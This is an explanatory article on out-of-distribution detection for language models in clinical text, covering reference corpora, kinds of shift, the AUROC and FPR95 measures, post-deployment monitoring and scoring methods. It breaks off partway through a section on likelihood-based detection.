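# Out-of-distribution detection for language models in clinical and specialised text

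## What does it mean for a clinical text to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine learning task of recognising inputs unlike the data developers used to build or test a model. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (natural language processing), by Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), identifies anomaly detection, outlier detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition as closely related tasks. In medicine, the inputs are often admission notes, radiology reports, discharge letters or questions that patients type into a chat window. A language model will usually respond to any of these, whether or not its training covered the subject.

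EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA both have this weakness. They are specialised versions of LLaMA 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. EYE-LLaMA's developers trained it on about 766,000 documents on ophthalmology, most of them research abstracts, and then on questions and answers about the eye. MentaLLaMA's developers trained it on about 105,000 pairs of instructions and responses on mental health, which they built from posts on sites such as Reddit and Twitter. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) asked both models questions from outside their fields. MentaLLaMA still tied most of its answers to mental health, and EYE-LLaMA mostly hallucinated, stating invented things as fact.

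Some specialised models leave certain questions unanswered. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes MIND, a psychiatry model that generally could not answer questions about drug interactions, and treats this as proper behaviour for a cautious system, since a clinician should handle such questions. But not all models do this reliably. In the experiments of *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, could decline medical questions but never did, even on altered versions that cut its accuracy from about 75% to about 60%. Microsoft's smaller phi-4 declined at most 9.9% of the time. These figures bear on the problem only indirectly, because an altered exam question is not necessarily out of distribution. They do suggest that a model's readiness to answer is poor evidence that the question lies within its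 competence, and that detecting out-of-distribution questions may require a method that doesn't rely on the model declining to answer.

### Reference corpus, score, threshold, alarm

A text is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference corpus, the collection of texts that defines what is normal for a given detector. Text is in distribution if it comes from the same source and circumstances as the reference corpus, and OOD if it comes from a source or circumstances that the corpus does not represent. For example, Gupta and colleagues used eye questions, which are normal for EYE-LLaMA, as OOD text for MentaLLaMA, and used mental-health material as OOD text for EYE-LLaMA.

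A detector reduces each text to one number. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole task as mapping high-dimensional data to a single score. Here we use a novelty score, which is higher when the text looks less like the reference corpus. Someone picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it sets off an alarm. (Some publications reverse the sign, scoring normality instead and raising the alarm when the score is too low.) How to respond to an alarm is a separate decision. The system might withhold its answer, ask for more information or pass the note to a person.

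Whether a text is out of distribution depends on where it came from, but a detector can use only the text itself. Some errors are therefore unavoidable. If the in-distribution texts are letters from an eye clinic, the clinic will occasionally produce a very unusual letter, and a letter from a neurology clinic may read much like one about eyes. A detector's false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution texts that it flags.

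Being out of distribution also differs from being hard to answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) deals with models that stay confident when a patient's history is incomplete or the clinical signs are ambiguous. Notes with these problems are common in hospital archives, so a detector with a good reference corpus should classify them as in-distribution, even though any diagnosis based on them is uncertain.

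### One strange text, or a changed stream

A detector can compare a single text with the reference corpus, or it can compare a whole stream of recent texts with the corpus to check whether the mixture has changed. These two tasks are easily confused. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) addresses the second. It defines a shift as a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the new data, so the definition does not apply to a single note.

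Suppose that a hospital produces 1,000 notes a day, that their novelty scores average 3, and that the threshold for flagging a single text is 8. One day a veterinary letter about a spaniel with kidney failure is sent to the wrong inbox and scores 10. The single-text alarm correctly goes off. The day's average rises from 3 to about 3.007, which is too small a change to trigger any sensible stream monitor, and nothing about the hospital's patients or its records has changed.

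Suppose that over one winter month the number of pneumonia notes rises from 50 a day to 150 while the daily total stays at 1,000. The reference corpus holds thousands of pneumonia notes and each new one resembles them, so no single note crosses the threshold, even though the stream has changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies this as sub-population shift, in which the data are a weighted mixture of groups and only the weights change. Here, pneumonia's weight has risen from 0.05 to 0.15. The average novelty score may not change either, if pneumonia notes score about the same as the rest, so a monitor for this kind of shift has to track something else, such as the share of notes on each subject.

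### Background shift and semantic shift

Researchers long tested OOD detectors by pairing two datasets more or less arbitrarily, such as film reviews and logic puzzles, and treating one as normal. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) objected that this did not specify what kind of difference a detector should find. They proposed splitting the features of a text x into semantic features φ_s(x), which carry information about the label y that the model has to predict, and background features φ_b(x), which are independent of y, so that p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)). A text counts as semantic shift or background shift depending on which set of features has changed more.

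Arora and colleagues illustrate background shift with a move from film reviews to book reviews, where words of praise stay much the same but "movie" is replaced by "book". A clinical equivalent would be a move to a second hospital that treats similar pneumonia patients but records their cases in checklists instead of paragraphs. Semantic shift occurs when the texts are about something new, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher, or when a model receives the first notes on a disease that is absent from its reference corpus. Arora and colleagues warn that a medical chatbot that fails to recognise a new disease variant could give faulty and possibly harmful advice.

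The paper's own results show that a "background" shift is not always harmless. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews was right 93.8% of the time on film reviews and 94.4% of the time on reviews of local businesses. But the accuracy of a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from a different domain, although the labels had also changed a little.

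Background and semantic features are harder to separate in hospital data than in theory. If only the intensive care unit uses a certain template, the page layout helps to predict whether the patient will die, so it is no longer purely background. The distinction also depends on the task. The difference between an admission note and a discharge letter is mostly background for a program that assigns diagnoses, but it is what a program that sorts incoming documents has to predict. Arora and colleagues themselves call the clean separation a simplifying assumption. Lang and colleagues adopt the same two categories but limit their formal definition of OOD detection to semantic shift, in which new classes appear. The checklist hospital would not count as OOD under that definition, but it does under the broader one used here.

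OOD texts also differ in how far they lie from the reference corpus. Near OOD text closely resembles it, and far OOD text is plainly different. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model that sorts dental complaints into three classes of lesion on near OOD cases, including loose dentures, jaw-joint pain and bleeding gums. A dentist could plausibly record any of these, but none belongs to the three classes. The study left out nonsense text as trivial to flag. A plumber's invoice would be far OOD for the same model. Distance and type of shift can vary separately, since a sister hospital with a slightly different letter template produces near OOD text through background shift alone. A high detection rate on far OOD text is weak evidence that a detector will catch cases like the dental ones, which a clinic is more likely to meet.

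### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians have older terms for a change in the joint distribution of inputs x (here, notes) and labels y (say, diagnoses).

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same: the hospital starts to see older patients, but a given note still points to the same diagnosis.
- Label shift, also known as prior probability shift or prevalence shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same: influenza becomes more common, but notes on influenza read as they did before.
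- Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same: the same findings now call for a different label.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a radiology example of concept shift, in which certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that once meant bacterial pneumonia might mean COVID-19 after 2020. Terms vary between papers, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name. For example, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which most others call concept shift.

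A detector given only the notes can respond only to changes in p(x), so it cannot detect pure concept shift, which leaves p(x) unchanged. Label shift, as in the pneumonia winter, normally changes p(x) because the overall mixture of notes depends on how common each disease is, but it does not make any single note unusual. Different kinds of shift can also occur together. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains that when staff change what they record and when, the data can show both covariate and concept shift, even if the patient population has not changed.

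### AUROC and FPR95 on ten notes

Nearly every test of a single-text detector uses the same two measures. A simple example has a reference corpus of letters from an eye clinic and ten new notes with invented scores.

| Note | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract follow-up | in-distribution | 1 |
| Glaucoma pressure check | in-distribution | 2 |
| Diabetic eye screening | in-distribution | 3 |
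| Migraine with visual disturbance | OOD | 4 |
| Conjunctivitis in a child | in-distribution | 5 |
| Sinus infection | OOD | 6 |
| Asthma review | OOD | 7 |
| Eye letter in a visiting doctor's odd style | in-distribution | 8 |
| Knee replacement | OOD | 9 |
| Veterinary letter | OOD | 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random in-distribution text. The curve plots the share of OOD texts caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. With five notes of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The migraine note scores higher than three of the in-distribution notes, the sinus and asthma notes score higher than four each, and the knee and veterinary notes score higher than all five. The OOD note therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Chance would give 0.5,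 and perfect separation would give 1.

FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts. Catching four of the five OOD texts here would be only 80%, so the detector has to catch all five, which means flagging everything that scores 4 or more. That threshold also flags two of the five in-distribution notes, the conjunctivitis note and the visiting doctor's letter, so the FPR95 is 40%.

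FPR95 is far more sensitive than AUROC to the hardest cases. If the migraine note had scored 1.5 instead of 4, AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, while FPR95 would double from 40% to 80%. The choice of test texts matters as much. For the same method, Hofmann and colleagues report an FPR95 of 4.67% on a news-summarisation task and 70.37% on English–French translation.

The name can also mislead, because papers define the measure differently. Arora and colleagues count false alarms among normal texts, as above, and write FAR95. Lang and colleagues treat the in-distribution texts as the positives, so they set the threshold where 95% of normal texts pass and count the OOD texts that also pass. On the ten notes, that threshold is just above 8, so the migraine, sinus and asthma notes pass and the result is 60% instead of 40%, from the same scores. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

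### Why clinical text is a hard setting

Hospital documents vary a great deal even when the disease is the same. *From admission to discharge* (Klug, Beckh and colleagues, 2024) follows a lung cancer patient through history-taking, biopsy, scans, heart and lung tests, a meeting of specialists and chemotherapy. Nearly every step produces its own document, mostly in free text. Research on clinical language processing mainly uses radiology reports, discharge letters and admission notes, overwhelmingly in English. An ordinary surgical report would look out of distribution compared with a reference corpus of the same make-up.

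Writing habits also vary locally. One doctor writes "68M, SOB x3d, CXR RLL infiltrate" and another writes that a man of 68 has been breathless for three days and that his chest X-ray shows a shadow in the lower right lung. The two notes describe the same patient but share almost no words. Identical abbreviations can also hide different meanings, since "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, depending on the department. *DeepJoint* (2022) points out that medical practice differs between hospitals, regions and countries, and shifts with policy and insurance incentives, so the content of the record can differ even for similar patients.

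Electronic records add text that nobody wrote for the particular patient. A template can fill half a page with normal findings, and a software update can change that wording in every note overnight. Doctors also copy yesterday's note into today's, which may hide what is new. The Stress Test, a dataset that Naik and colleagues built in 2018 to expose common errors of language models, includes sentences with the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times at the end. When Arora and colleagues ran a detector based on a language model's word predictions on these sentences, it rated them as more normal than ordinary text, with an AUROC of about 0.20, far below chance. Copied clinical notes differ from these padded sentences, but a detector could plausibly miss one new sentence among pages of repetition in the same way.

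De-identification makes research notes differ from hospital ward notes in ways that have no clinical meaning. To protect privacy, research collections often replace names, dates and places with tags, blanks or invented substitutes, while ward notes contain the real ones. A detector that uses a de-identified collection as its reference corpus may give every ward note a higher out-of-distribution score just because it contains these real details.

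## Which texts should count as normal?

A hospital could use a de-identified research collection as its reference corpus. It could also use its language model's training data, the notes used to test the model, last month's notes from its own wards, or synthetic notes from another language model.

### One child's note, two corpora

Suppose that a children's doctor writes: "Boy of 3, 14 kg. Barking cough and stridor overnight. Croup. Dexamethasone 0.15 mg/kg. Home with mum." (Croup is a common childhood infection of the airway, and stridor is the harsh breathing noise that it causes.)

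A very simple detector could score five terms in this note by rarity, using −log₁₀ of the share of reference notes that contain each term. A term found in one note out of 10 scores 1, and a term found in one out of 100 scores 2. The note's novelty score is the average of the five term scores. The shares below are invented.

| Term | Whole-hospital corpus | Score | Adult-ward corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
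| croup | 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| stridor | 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| mum | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| mg/kg | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| dexamethasone | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.4** | | **2.6** |

With a threshold of 2 for both, the note passes against the whole-hospital corpus and sets off an alarm against the adult-ward corpus. Both results are correct for their corpus, and which one the hospital wants depends on how it uses the language model. If the model suggests drug doses and its developers tested it only on adults, the hospital needs the alarm, which the whole-hospital corpus would suppress. If the model only sends each note to the right department, and somebody has tested it on notes from every ward, the adult-ward corpus will produce a useless alarm for nearly every child.

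People often fail to write down limits of this kind. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts about documenting health datasets. One gave the example of a dataset restricted to patients over 18, and also said that they could infer a lot about a set of X-rays from the name of a particular neonatal unit, but that most people could infer nothing. A reference corpus needs a record of its patients' ages, its sites, its dates and its rules for including notes, because without that record nobody can interpret an alarm raised by comparing a text with the corpus.

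### The candidates

| Reference corpus | What an alarm means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text is unlike almost anything in a very broad collection | Common kinds of text that do not belong in a clinic |
| Fine-tuning data | The text is unlike the examples that specialised the model | Kinds of text that were among the examples but that the model still handles badly |
| Validation texts | Nobody has measured the model's accuracy on texts like this one | Errors on familiar-looking texts |
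| Recent local notes | The text is unusual for this hospital at this time | Common local texts on which nobody has tested the model |
| Synthetic notes | The text is unlike what the generator wrote | Oddities that the generator also produced |

Pretraining data are the large body of text from which a model first learns language. Companies often keep them secret, and they would be too broad to define what is normal anyway. The internet has plenty of writing about sick dogs, so the misdirected letter about a spaniel's kidneys would probably look ordinary. Pretraining data could still be used to identify subjects that are too recent for the model. Lang and colleagues point out that training texts stop at a cut-off date and that new tasks may appear after it.

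Researchers usually treat the fine-tuning data, the smaller collection that adapts a model to its task, as the standard of normality. The survey by Lang and colleagues also formally defines in-distribution data as the labelled training set. This works well when a hospital trains a classifier on its own notes and then applies it to more of them. It would suit EYE-LLaMA less well, because its developers trained it mostly on research abstracts, and a routine letter from an eye clinic could be flagged simply because it doesn't read like an abstract. A hospital that only writes prompts for a general-purpose model has no fine-tuning data to use as a standard.

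Validation texts are those on which developers or hospital staff have compared the model's output with correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses data from before a model's deployment as the reference, and tests the hypothesis that data from after deployment follow the same distribution (p_t0 = p_t1). The paper also cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. A hospital may therefore have to ask the vendor for validation texts or assemble its own.

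Recent local notes are easier to collect, but they show only what the hospital writes, which may include notes the model can't handle. If the children's ward starts using a model tested only on adults' notes, the ward's notes will enter the corpus within months. The detector will then stop flagging them, even though nobody has tested the model on children's notes.

### Is every clinical text out of distribution?

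Kellogg, Ye and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, a preprint of November 2025. They argue that older ideas of drift do not carry over directly to general-purpose models. They start from conventional clinical software, such as a model that predicts sepsis, which developers train for one task on one bounded population. The model always fits that population a little too closely. Populations change, so its accuracy will fall sooner or later, and it makes sense to watch for the change.

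General-purpose language models are not trained for a particular clinical task or population, but they can draft notes from recorded consultations, answer clinical questions and translate instructions for patients. If a model already handles texts far from its training data, a further change in the patients won't necessarily worsen its performance. Kellogg and colleagues expect performance to vary for other reasons, including the wording of prompts, changes in medical knowledge and the setting in which people use the model.

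Kellogg and colleagues write in a figure caption that all clinical datasets are out of distribution for these models, but in the main text they write that "many—probably most" clinical tasks are. Both wordings remain in the version that Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in *npj Digital Medicine*. The weaker wording is easier to defend because, as they write in the same passage, the training data is often unknown, and nobody can show that unknown data contains no clinical text.

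If the stronger wording were right, a detector with the pretraining data as its reference corpus would flag every note in the hospital, so its alarms would be uninformative. That is a good reason to reject pretraining data as the standard, but not to reject the other candidates. The croup note would still differ just as much from the adult-ward notes.

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring each capability rather than each task. A capability is a general function that many tasks share, such as summarising, extracting facts or translating. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Reviewers notice a few omissions in each task, too few to stand out. When they pool the three tasks, they find that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input solves the problem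 in all three.

Pooling results across tasks can reveal a problem that isn't clear from any one task. Suppose that 1% of outputs normally leave out something important, and that reviewers check 200 outputs from each of three tasks. They expect two omissions per task and find four. Chance alone would produce four or more in a given task about 14% of the time, so no single task looks alarming. Across all three tasks, they expect six omissions and find 12, and chance would produce 12 or more only about 2% of the time.

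Capability-based monitoring mostly examines what the model produces. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and that people review the cases it flags. This could catch errors on ordinary notes, which a detector of unusual inputs would not flag. The screening model also needs checking, and many of the proposed measures still depend on human reviewers. The preprint reports no experiment, so it is unclear how much the approach would improve on older monitoring.

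Kellogg and colleagues also keep more of the older approach than a reader would expect from their opening argument. In the journal version, they include "input robustness and feature drift" in what they would monitor for every capability, with input length as one possible measure. In another imagined case, a rare word fragment that appears many times in one patient's notes triggers biased language, and the hospital filters the input in response. They expect language models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and they would keep separate monitoring for very high-risk uses.

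### Normality defined by the validated use

One reply to Kellogg and colleagues is that the notes used to test a model for a particular purpose can define what is normal, instead of its training data. Those notes then serve as the reference corpus, and an alarm means that the evidence for the model's accuracy does not cover the new note. This works even if the pretraining data are secret.

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, took this approach with records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, which were tables of measurements and categories rather than free text. They wanted to protect a model that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care after discharge. Because the model is first used at discharge, they treated patients on their last day in the unit as in-distribution. Patients on earlier days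 counted as OOD, as did those who died in the unit or moved to another hospital.

Ventilated patients are common in intensive care, but they were OOD for this model. The best detector gave them clearly higher novelty scores, although no field in the data directly recorded ventilation. It also distinguished almost perfectly between patients four to five days from discharge and those on their last day. The same patients would have looked normal if the reference corpus had consisted of all recent records from the unit.

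*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also organises monitoring around use. Developers track drift in each product, the organisations that adopt it check its safety in their own workflows, and their findings inform the requirements for the next version. A reference corpus could grow the same way, with children's notes added once someone has tested the model on them.

The reply deals with the problem of secret training data but does not fully answer the objection. A model may do just as well on children's notes as on adults', so this kind of alarm shows a gap in the evidence, and we can infer little from it about whether the answer is wrong. A hospital may also use one model for dozens of tasks, and validating a separate corpus for each would take a lot of work. Tasks that use the same notes could share a corpus if each task has been tested on it.

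Model updates are another difficulty. Kellogg and colleagues note that customers may not know when a vendor has changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Earlier test results may then no longer apply, and a detector that compares only notes cannot reveal this, because the incoming notes look the same as before. The reply also rests mainly on work with predictive models, and Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude large language models from their paper.

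Validation texts still seem the best default for alarms on single notes, because staff can respond to an alarm by treating the output as untested. A hospital can also monitor outputs by capability.

### One hospital or several, one specialty or all

A corpus from one hospital makes that hospital's practices part of what counts as normal. These include how it assigns standard codes to diagnoses and procedures, as *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation* (2025) observes. The detector may then flag letters from a neighbouring hospital even when the patients are similar.

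Pooling notes from several hospitals reduces these alarms, but it also hides some changes. If hospital A adopts hospital B's checklist, all of A's new notes will still resemble B's notes in the pool. Hospitals that share a model can avoid this by recording the source of each note and comparing each hospital's new notes with both the pool and that hospital's own past notes.

Combining specialties raises a similar problem. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector can wrongly flag members of a group that is rare in the training data. If only 20 of 10,000 notes in a corpus come from dermatology, for example, the detector may flag a note about an ordinary rash. They consider modelling what is normal for each class of patient separately, but reject this because a hospital would have to predict a new patient's class before checking whether the patient was in distribution.

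A department is easier to handle than a predicted class, since the record system usually stores the department with the note. A hospital can keep a corpus for each department, or at least measure each department's false alarm rate separately. But every split leaves fewer notes in each corpus.

### Seasons, and fixed or rolling windows

A corpus from June to August contains few influenza notes, so a stream monitor that relies on it will probably raise an alarm every winter. Twelve months of notes include every season and may be enough for judging single texts, but they are a poor standard for a stream in January, when influenza is normally more common than in an average month. A better standard is earlier Januaries, preferably several, since any one winter may have been unusual.

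A hospital must also decide whether to keep the corpus fixed or to let it roll forward, adding new notes and dropping old ones. A rolling corpus stays up to date, but it absorbs slow drift. Suppose software helps draft 10% of a hospital's notes, and this share rises by one percentage point a month. The monitor raises an alarm when the current month's share differs from the reference corpus's share by more than five points. A rolling corpus of the previous three months is always two points behind, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even after two years, when the share has reached 34%. A corpus fixed at the starting level of 10% triggers an alarm in the sixth month.

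A fixed corpus has the opposite weakness, because once a software update changes the layout of every note, the same alarm can continue for months after everyone knows the cause. Some alarms raised against an old corpus are still useful, though. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictive models performed drastically worse on medical data only a couple of years away from the training data.

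A hospital can reasonably keep both windows. A fixed corpus of validation texts shows whether the test results still apply to incoming notes, and a rolling corpus of local notes shows whether something has changed suddenly. The fixed corpus should change only after somebody has retested the model on newer notes. Each version needs a date and a description. The machine learning researchers whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed often asked what had changed between versions of health datasets, and why.

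### Keeping abnormal texts out

A detector treats mistakes in its reference corpus as normal. If the corpus includes a few misdirected veterinary letters, the next one will have a close match and may go unnoticed. Similarly, a corpus of recent notes could include the first cases of a new disease, and later cases may then be missed.

Simple rules remove some of these texts. The hospital can apply the inclusion criteria for the model's use to the corpus too, and discard empty files, notes in the wrong language and notes from departments where the model won't be used. It should also limit copies. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier audit that found several thousand duplicated books in BookCorpus, which companies have used to train language models. In a hospital, one long-stay patient may have 60 almost identical daily notes, which would give that patient's illness too much weight.

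Rules will miss some errors, so people need to read the strangest notes. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that medical professionals inspect the records with the highest novelty scores, along with the features that contributed most to each score. The reviewers should remove a note only if it does not belong. Automatically cutting the top 1% would also remove notes about rare diseases and notes written in unusual styles, and the detector would then raise more false alarms on legitimate notes.

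### How many texts are enough?

The number of normal notes needed depends on the detector. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for a change need more data when each case has many features, as a text does. According to Zadorozhny and colleagues, kernel density estimation, a standard scoring method, gets exponentially worse as the number of features grows, while methods that first compress the data are less affected. Adding notes can also slow down methods that compare each new case with its nearest neighbours, and make them use a lot of memory.

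The rarest kind of note that the hospital wants to treat as normal sets a rough minimum size for the corpus. If that kind makes up a share p of all notes, the chance that a random corpus of n notes contains none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). To have a 95% chance of including at least one example, the hospital needs about 3/p notes, which is 300 for a kind that makes up 1% of the total and 3,000 for one that makes up 0.1%. One example is rarely enough to show how much such notes vary, so a more useful target might be ten examples, or about 10,000 notes when p is 0.1%. The hospital also needs to hold back additional notes as a calibration set for setting the threshold.

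### Can synthetic notes stand in for real ones?

Privacy law makes real clinical notes hard to collect and harder to share, so synthetic notes are an attractive alternative. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) describes SPARCLING-DE, a collection of 1,019 German discharge letters written by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lehmann and Werthebach built it to test software that removes personal details, but they also measured how much it differs from other collections.

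One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two collections and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)],

where the sums run over all words w. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when the collections share no words.

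| Collections compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| SPARCLING-DE and GraSCCo (63 German documents) | 0.351 |
| 63 letters from SPARCLING-DE and GraSCCo | 0.382 |
| GraSCCo and GERNERMED (1,000 short German texts) | 0.551 |
| i2b2 and MIMIC-IV (two collections of real English notes) | 0.357 |
| SPARCLING-DE and 63 of its own letters | 0.151 |

The synthetic letters are thus closer to GraSCCo than GERNERMED is, and about as close as two collections of real English notes are to each other. Lehmann and Werthebach warn against taking this as proof that they reproduced the real distribution, because GraSCCo has only 63 documents and shares a limited vocabulary with their letters. A random sample of 63 notes has a 53% chance of missing a kind of note that makes up 1% of all notes. Similarly, the last row of the table shows that even a collection and a small sample of itself differ by 0.151.

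The comparison has other weaknesses. Medical experts made GraSCCo by altering real letters, so it is not raw hospital text. GERNERMED is machine-translated, and its texts average 102 characters, compared with 3,947 in GraSCCo. The large gap of 0.551 may therefore come partly from comparing fragments with full documents, which would make 0.351 look better than it should.

The letters may not serve well as a reference corpus. Lehmann and Werthebach deliberately included rare diseases, typing errors and trick cases, all of which would then count as normal. When Gemini 3.7 Flash rated overall realism from 1 to 5, the synthetic letters averaged 2.08, GraSCCo 3.46 and MIMIC-IV 4.95. Less careful generation can produce too narrow a corpus. When Lehmann and Werthebach stopped supplying a random patient profile for each letter, all 100 letters in their test were about cardiology, so a letter about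 a broken hip would count as novel by comparison.

Synthetic notes can also differ from real ones in length and style. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) generated notes of two or three sentences, about 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, while the real notes in their main benchmark averaged 859 tokens. They point out that some privacy-protection methods remove a hospital's own writing style, which a local reference corpus has to represent. In their experiments, greater distance between collections was moderately correlated with more de-identification errors.

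Synthetic notes are probably more useful as additions to a corpus of real notes, for example to represent a rare condition for which the hospital has only two or three letters. A hospital that has to use a fully synthetic corpus can first score a few hundred of its own ordinary notes against it and count how many set off an alarm. If most do, the detector is mainly separating real notes from synthetic ones.

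## How does a detector score a single text?

Once a hospital has a reference corpus, it needs a formula that turns each new note into a novelty score. Most published formulas belong to a few families, which measure different things and need different kinds of access to the language model.

| Score | High when | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No class gets a high probability | Class probabilities |
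| Perplexity | The words are hard to predict | The probability of every token in the note |
| Likelihood ratio | Fine-tuning did little to make the words more predictable | The same probabilities from two models |
| Embedding distance | The note's vector lies far from those of the reference notes | A model's internal vectors |
| Token pooling, typicality | The note's vectors do not fit the usual pattern | A model's internal vectors |

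Gupta and colleagues used another score on EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA. It measures how much of the network can be switched off at random before the model's answer changes.

### Low confidence in the predicted class

Suppose that a program sorts letters into eye, heart and lung. It computes a raw score z_k for each class k, and a step known as softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

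p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The novelty score is 1 − max_k p(y = k | x), so it is high when even the most probable class has a low probability. If a text gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the most probable class has a probability of 94% and the text's novelty score is 0.06. A letter about a broken hip might get raw scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, in which case the highest probability is only 39% and the novelty score is 0.61.

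The typical failure is a confident answer to a text that belongs to none of the classes. The probabilities must add up to 1 across eye, heart and lung, so a hip letter that mentions an old cataract operation could easily get 94% for "eye". A variant, the energy score, keeps some information that softmax discards. It is log Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_k is the raw score for class k, and a text with a low energy score counts as novel. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as 14, 11 and 10, but the energy scores are about 4.1 and 14.1.

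Confidence takes almost no extra computation, because a classifier already produces the probabilities, but a model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) had the model write the name of a class and used the probability of the first token of each possible name, such as "posi" for "positive". This doesn't help with a model that summarises hospital stays, because its output isn't a class name.

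A model's confidence is also useful only if it falls on inputs the model handles poorly, and medical fine-tuning can weaken that relationship. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version tuned on medical text. In one test the models chose the definition of a medical term from five options, and in the other they judged whether a term in a patient's record was jargon. UltraMedical was less accurate on both tests. It scored 74.1% on definitions, compared with 76.1% for the general model (with overlapping confidence intervals), and 53.1% on jargon, compared with 58.8%. It was also overconfident on both tests, in the answers where its confidence was highest.

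On the jargon test, UltraMedical made 368 errors that the general model avoided, and in 367 of them it mistook an ordinary term for jargon. In these errors, its raw scores for the two answers differed by an average of 3.04, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. The general model made 197 errors that UltraMedical avoided, with an average difference of 1.64, or about 84% confidence. Keng and Sun tested only one tuned model, on multiple-choice questions that were not out of distribution. Their result is still a good reason for a hospital to compare a medically tuned model's confidence with its accuracy on the hospital's own notes before using that confidence as a novelty score.

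### Low likelihood, or high perplexity

A language model splits a text into tokens x_1, …, x_N and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})].

To build a detector, developers fine-tune a language model on the reference corpus and use its perplexity on each new note as the novelty score. If four tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 8, the same as if the model had faced eight equally likely tokens at every step. (The formula in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* lacks the minus sign, so it gives the inverse of perplexity, and a low value rather than a high one means novel.) Perplexity needs no class labels, but it requires the probability of every token in the note, which rules out any commercial service that returns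 only the generated answer.

Dividing by N matters because each extra token would otherwise lower the likelihood, so a long ordinary letter could look stranger than a short peculiar one. Arora and colleagues tried the score without this division and found it highly sensitive to length.

The average can still mislead when a model splits a rare word into several tokens. Suppose "dexamethasone" becomes three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.95. Only the first token is surprising, and the perplexity over the three is about 10. If the word were a single token with the same overall probability, its perplexity would be over 1,000. A note full of unfamiliar drug names could therefore look fairly ordinary. Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) warn in *CardioLM* of a similar effect in models that predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it.

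Perplexity detectors typically fail because they use how hard a text is to predict as a measure of how unfamiliar it is. Terse notes full of measurements and abbreviations are hard to predict even in the hospital that writes them. Bland or repetitive text is easy to predict whatever its source, which is why the sentences padded with "and true is true" got such normal perplexity scores.

### Why likelihood reacts to style and confidence to class meaning

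Arora and colleagues offered an explanation in 2021, based on their division of a text into semantic features φ_s(x) and background features φ_b(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class is

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b(x) | y) p(φ_s(x) | y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) p(y).

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes. It remains in the likelihood of the text, p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) p(φ_b(x)).

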